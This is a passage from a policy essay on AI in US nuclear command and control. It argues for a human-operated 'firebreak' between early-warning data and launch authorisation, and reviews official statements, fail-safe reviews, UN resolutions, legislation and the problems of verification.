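American officers have a serious case for more integration. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a symposium where Major General Ty Neuman, of the command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said the next NC3 system would produce too much data for people to process unaided. He also thought that AI, unlike a human operator, could find the fastest and safest path for an order when some communication links were compromised. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, wanted to be able to offer a president options in a few minutes instead of a couple of hours.

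The argument about communications is the strongest, and it supports the case for a firebreak. If software made an order more likely to get through after an attack, a president could wait longer and a translator would have more time. The software must only carry orders, without being able to create or alter them.

Cotton's argument depends on what starts the software. If a president asks for options and the software prepares them quickly, the president has more time to think. If a warning starts it automatically, a false alarm produces strike plans before anyone has judged whether an attack is under way. A state could allow the first and prohibit the second without slowing its planning.

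Better data is also valuable, but combining it can hide where it came from. Neuman conceded that if the underlying data was corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output was right, and said this was why a human had to stay in the loop. But a person who sees only that output can't tell whether it is right either. Neuman described the person's job as making sure that the data being transmitted "is exactly right". Without an independent source, that job is closer to relaying the data than interpreting it.

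Kimball replies to the case for integration that speed can outrun human oversight. The Pentagon also has yet to show fully what the connections would achieve. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide spending on CJADC2 and measure the programme's progress. This criticism of the programme's management doesn't mean the idea is wrong, but it is a reason not to give up a tested safeguard for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

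### Fail-safe reviews and the Rome appeal

A government can examine how its own systems are connected without another country's agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative promotes fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also wants reviewers to look beyond the command system, because AI used in intelligence or cyber operations can affect how leaders interpret a warning.

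Such a review would help a firebreak most by mapping every route by which warning data can reach the people and machines that authorise or prepare a launch. Reviewers could then feed a fictitious missile count into an isolated copy of the system and record where it appeared. The map might show routes that staff don't know about, since in 1980 NORAD's staff did not know what their own computers were sending to other command posts.

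In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders met in and near Rome, joined by experts from AI companies. The resulting Rome Declaration called for fail-safe reviews, longer decision times, human control and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. "Reckless" would be hard to use in a treaty because every government will say its own integration is careful.

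The European Leadership Network's commentary on the declaration is more specific. It says decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. These conditions come closer to requiring human translation than any of the official promises do. But a state could meet them and still send the AI's assessment directly to the president, who would then have to do the translator's work in a few minutes.

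### Votes, talks and bills

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight of these systems, and to ensure that the systems would not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The word "operationalizing" matters because the earlier promises don't say how they would work in practice. The resolution isn't binding, and it doesn't mention separating warning from authorisation.

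Other UN discussions, on autonomous weapons in general, have produced more detailed ideas about human control. A 2024 report by the secretary-general listed what states thought operators needed, including enough information about the system and its surroundings and the ability to interrupt it. By that standard, a nuclear warning officer would need to see more than the software's conclusion. Agreement seems distant, though. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the outcome of the November 2026 talks, which left open whether any future measures would be binding.

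Talks among the nuclear powers have done no better. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended in May without an agreed document. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States has proposed working groups, missile launch notices and crisis communications among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but that the five have not reached consensus. It is unclear whether the United States and China have followed up on what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. Jiang says that several groups of Chinese, American and European experts are holding unofficial talks on how to extend that commitment.

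Launch notices would particularly help a translator, who could match a detected missile with an announced test. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile and reportedly gave the United States little notice. Russia and the United States still say they support notifying each other of launches.

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI, early warning or human control. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable, and that Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals. But the dialogue would include the three states with the largest arsenals, and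 keeping a person between early warning and launch authorisation would be a suitable subject because it requires no state to give up a weapon.

Bills in the US Congress would mostly give lawmakers information. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence act comes with a request that the Pentagon report on its arms-control activities, and the Senate version comes with a request for briefings on possible risk-reduction measures with Russia and China. Another House bill would give a permanent legal basis to the State Department centre that handles nuclear risk-reduction messages. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none would require a gap between warning and authorisation. Congress could come closer to requiring one with a small change, by extending section 1638 to cover actions that inform the president's decisions as well as those that execute them, and by defining what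 the responsible officer must be able to check.

### Could another state verify a firebreak?

Traditional arms control has relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. AI software has no equivalent physical signature. An inspector who examined a program in the morning could not tell whether its owner had replaced it by the afternoon.

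A gap in the wiring is easier to inspect than a software rule, because a person can see that no cable joins two machines. The inspector would still have to rule out a connection elsewhere. If one of the estimated 250 systems in American nuclear command, control and communications contained a hidden link and inspectors examined 25 at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of examining the system with the link. No government is likely to allow even that, since a map of the connections would help an enemy attack them.

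States could watch each other's behaviour instead. If bombers started their engines within seconds of a missile launch, a rival might conclude that no person had interpreted the warning. But a slow reaction wouldn't prove that a person had interpreted it, because the equipment could have caused the delay. A quick reaction could also come from an officer who merely copied a message. Deliberately testing a rival's reaction would mean giving it a false warning.

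Partial reassurance is more realistic. Governments could publish the rule that no data passes from warning to authorisation without an officer's statement, describe the officer's duties and let warning officers from both sides compare procedures in general terms. Kimball proposes regular reports on how states use AI in nuclear command, submitted to a standing group of government experts. Jiang makes recommendations for China and the United States, admitting that they fall far short of "credible and verifiable assurances" but considering them better than doing nothing. Perry World House says armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would become obsolete more slowly than the pace of AI research might suggest.

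Verification also matters less for a firebreak than for a limit on missiles. A country that secretly keeps extra missiles gains an advantage over a rival that obeys the treaty, but one that secretly connects its warning system to its launch system mainly increases its own risk of starting a war by mistake. This endangers its rival too, but the rival would not become safer by removing its own firebreak. Each state therefore has a reason to build a firebreak without waiting for proof that the others have.

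There are two exceptions. A state that relies on launch under attack may fear that announcing a delay would tempt an enemy to strike first, so it might adopt a firebreak secretly. A state that wants to frighten its opponents with an automated threat may prefer them to believe it has no firebreak. In both cases, a rival would learn little from the lack of an announcement about what happens inside the command centre.
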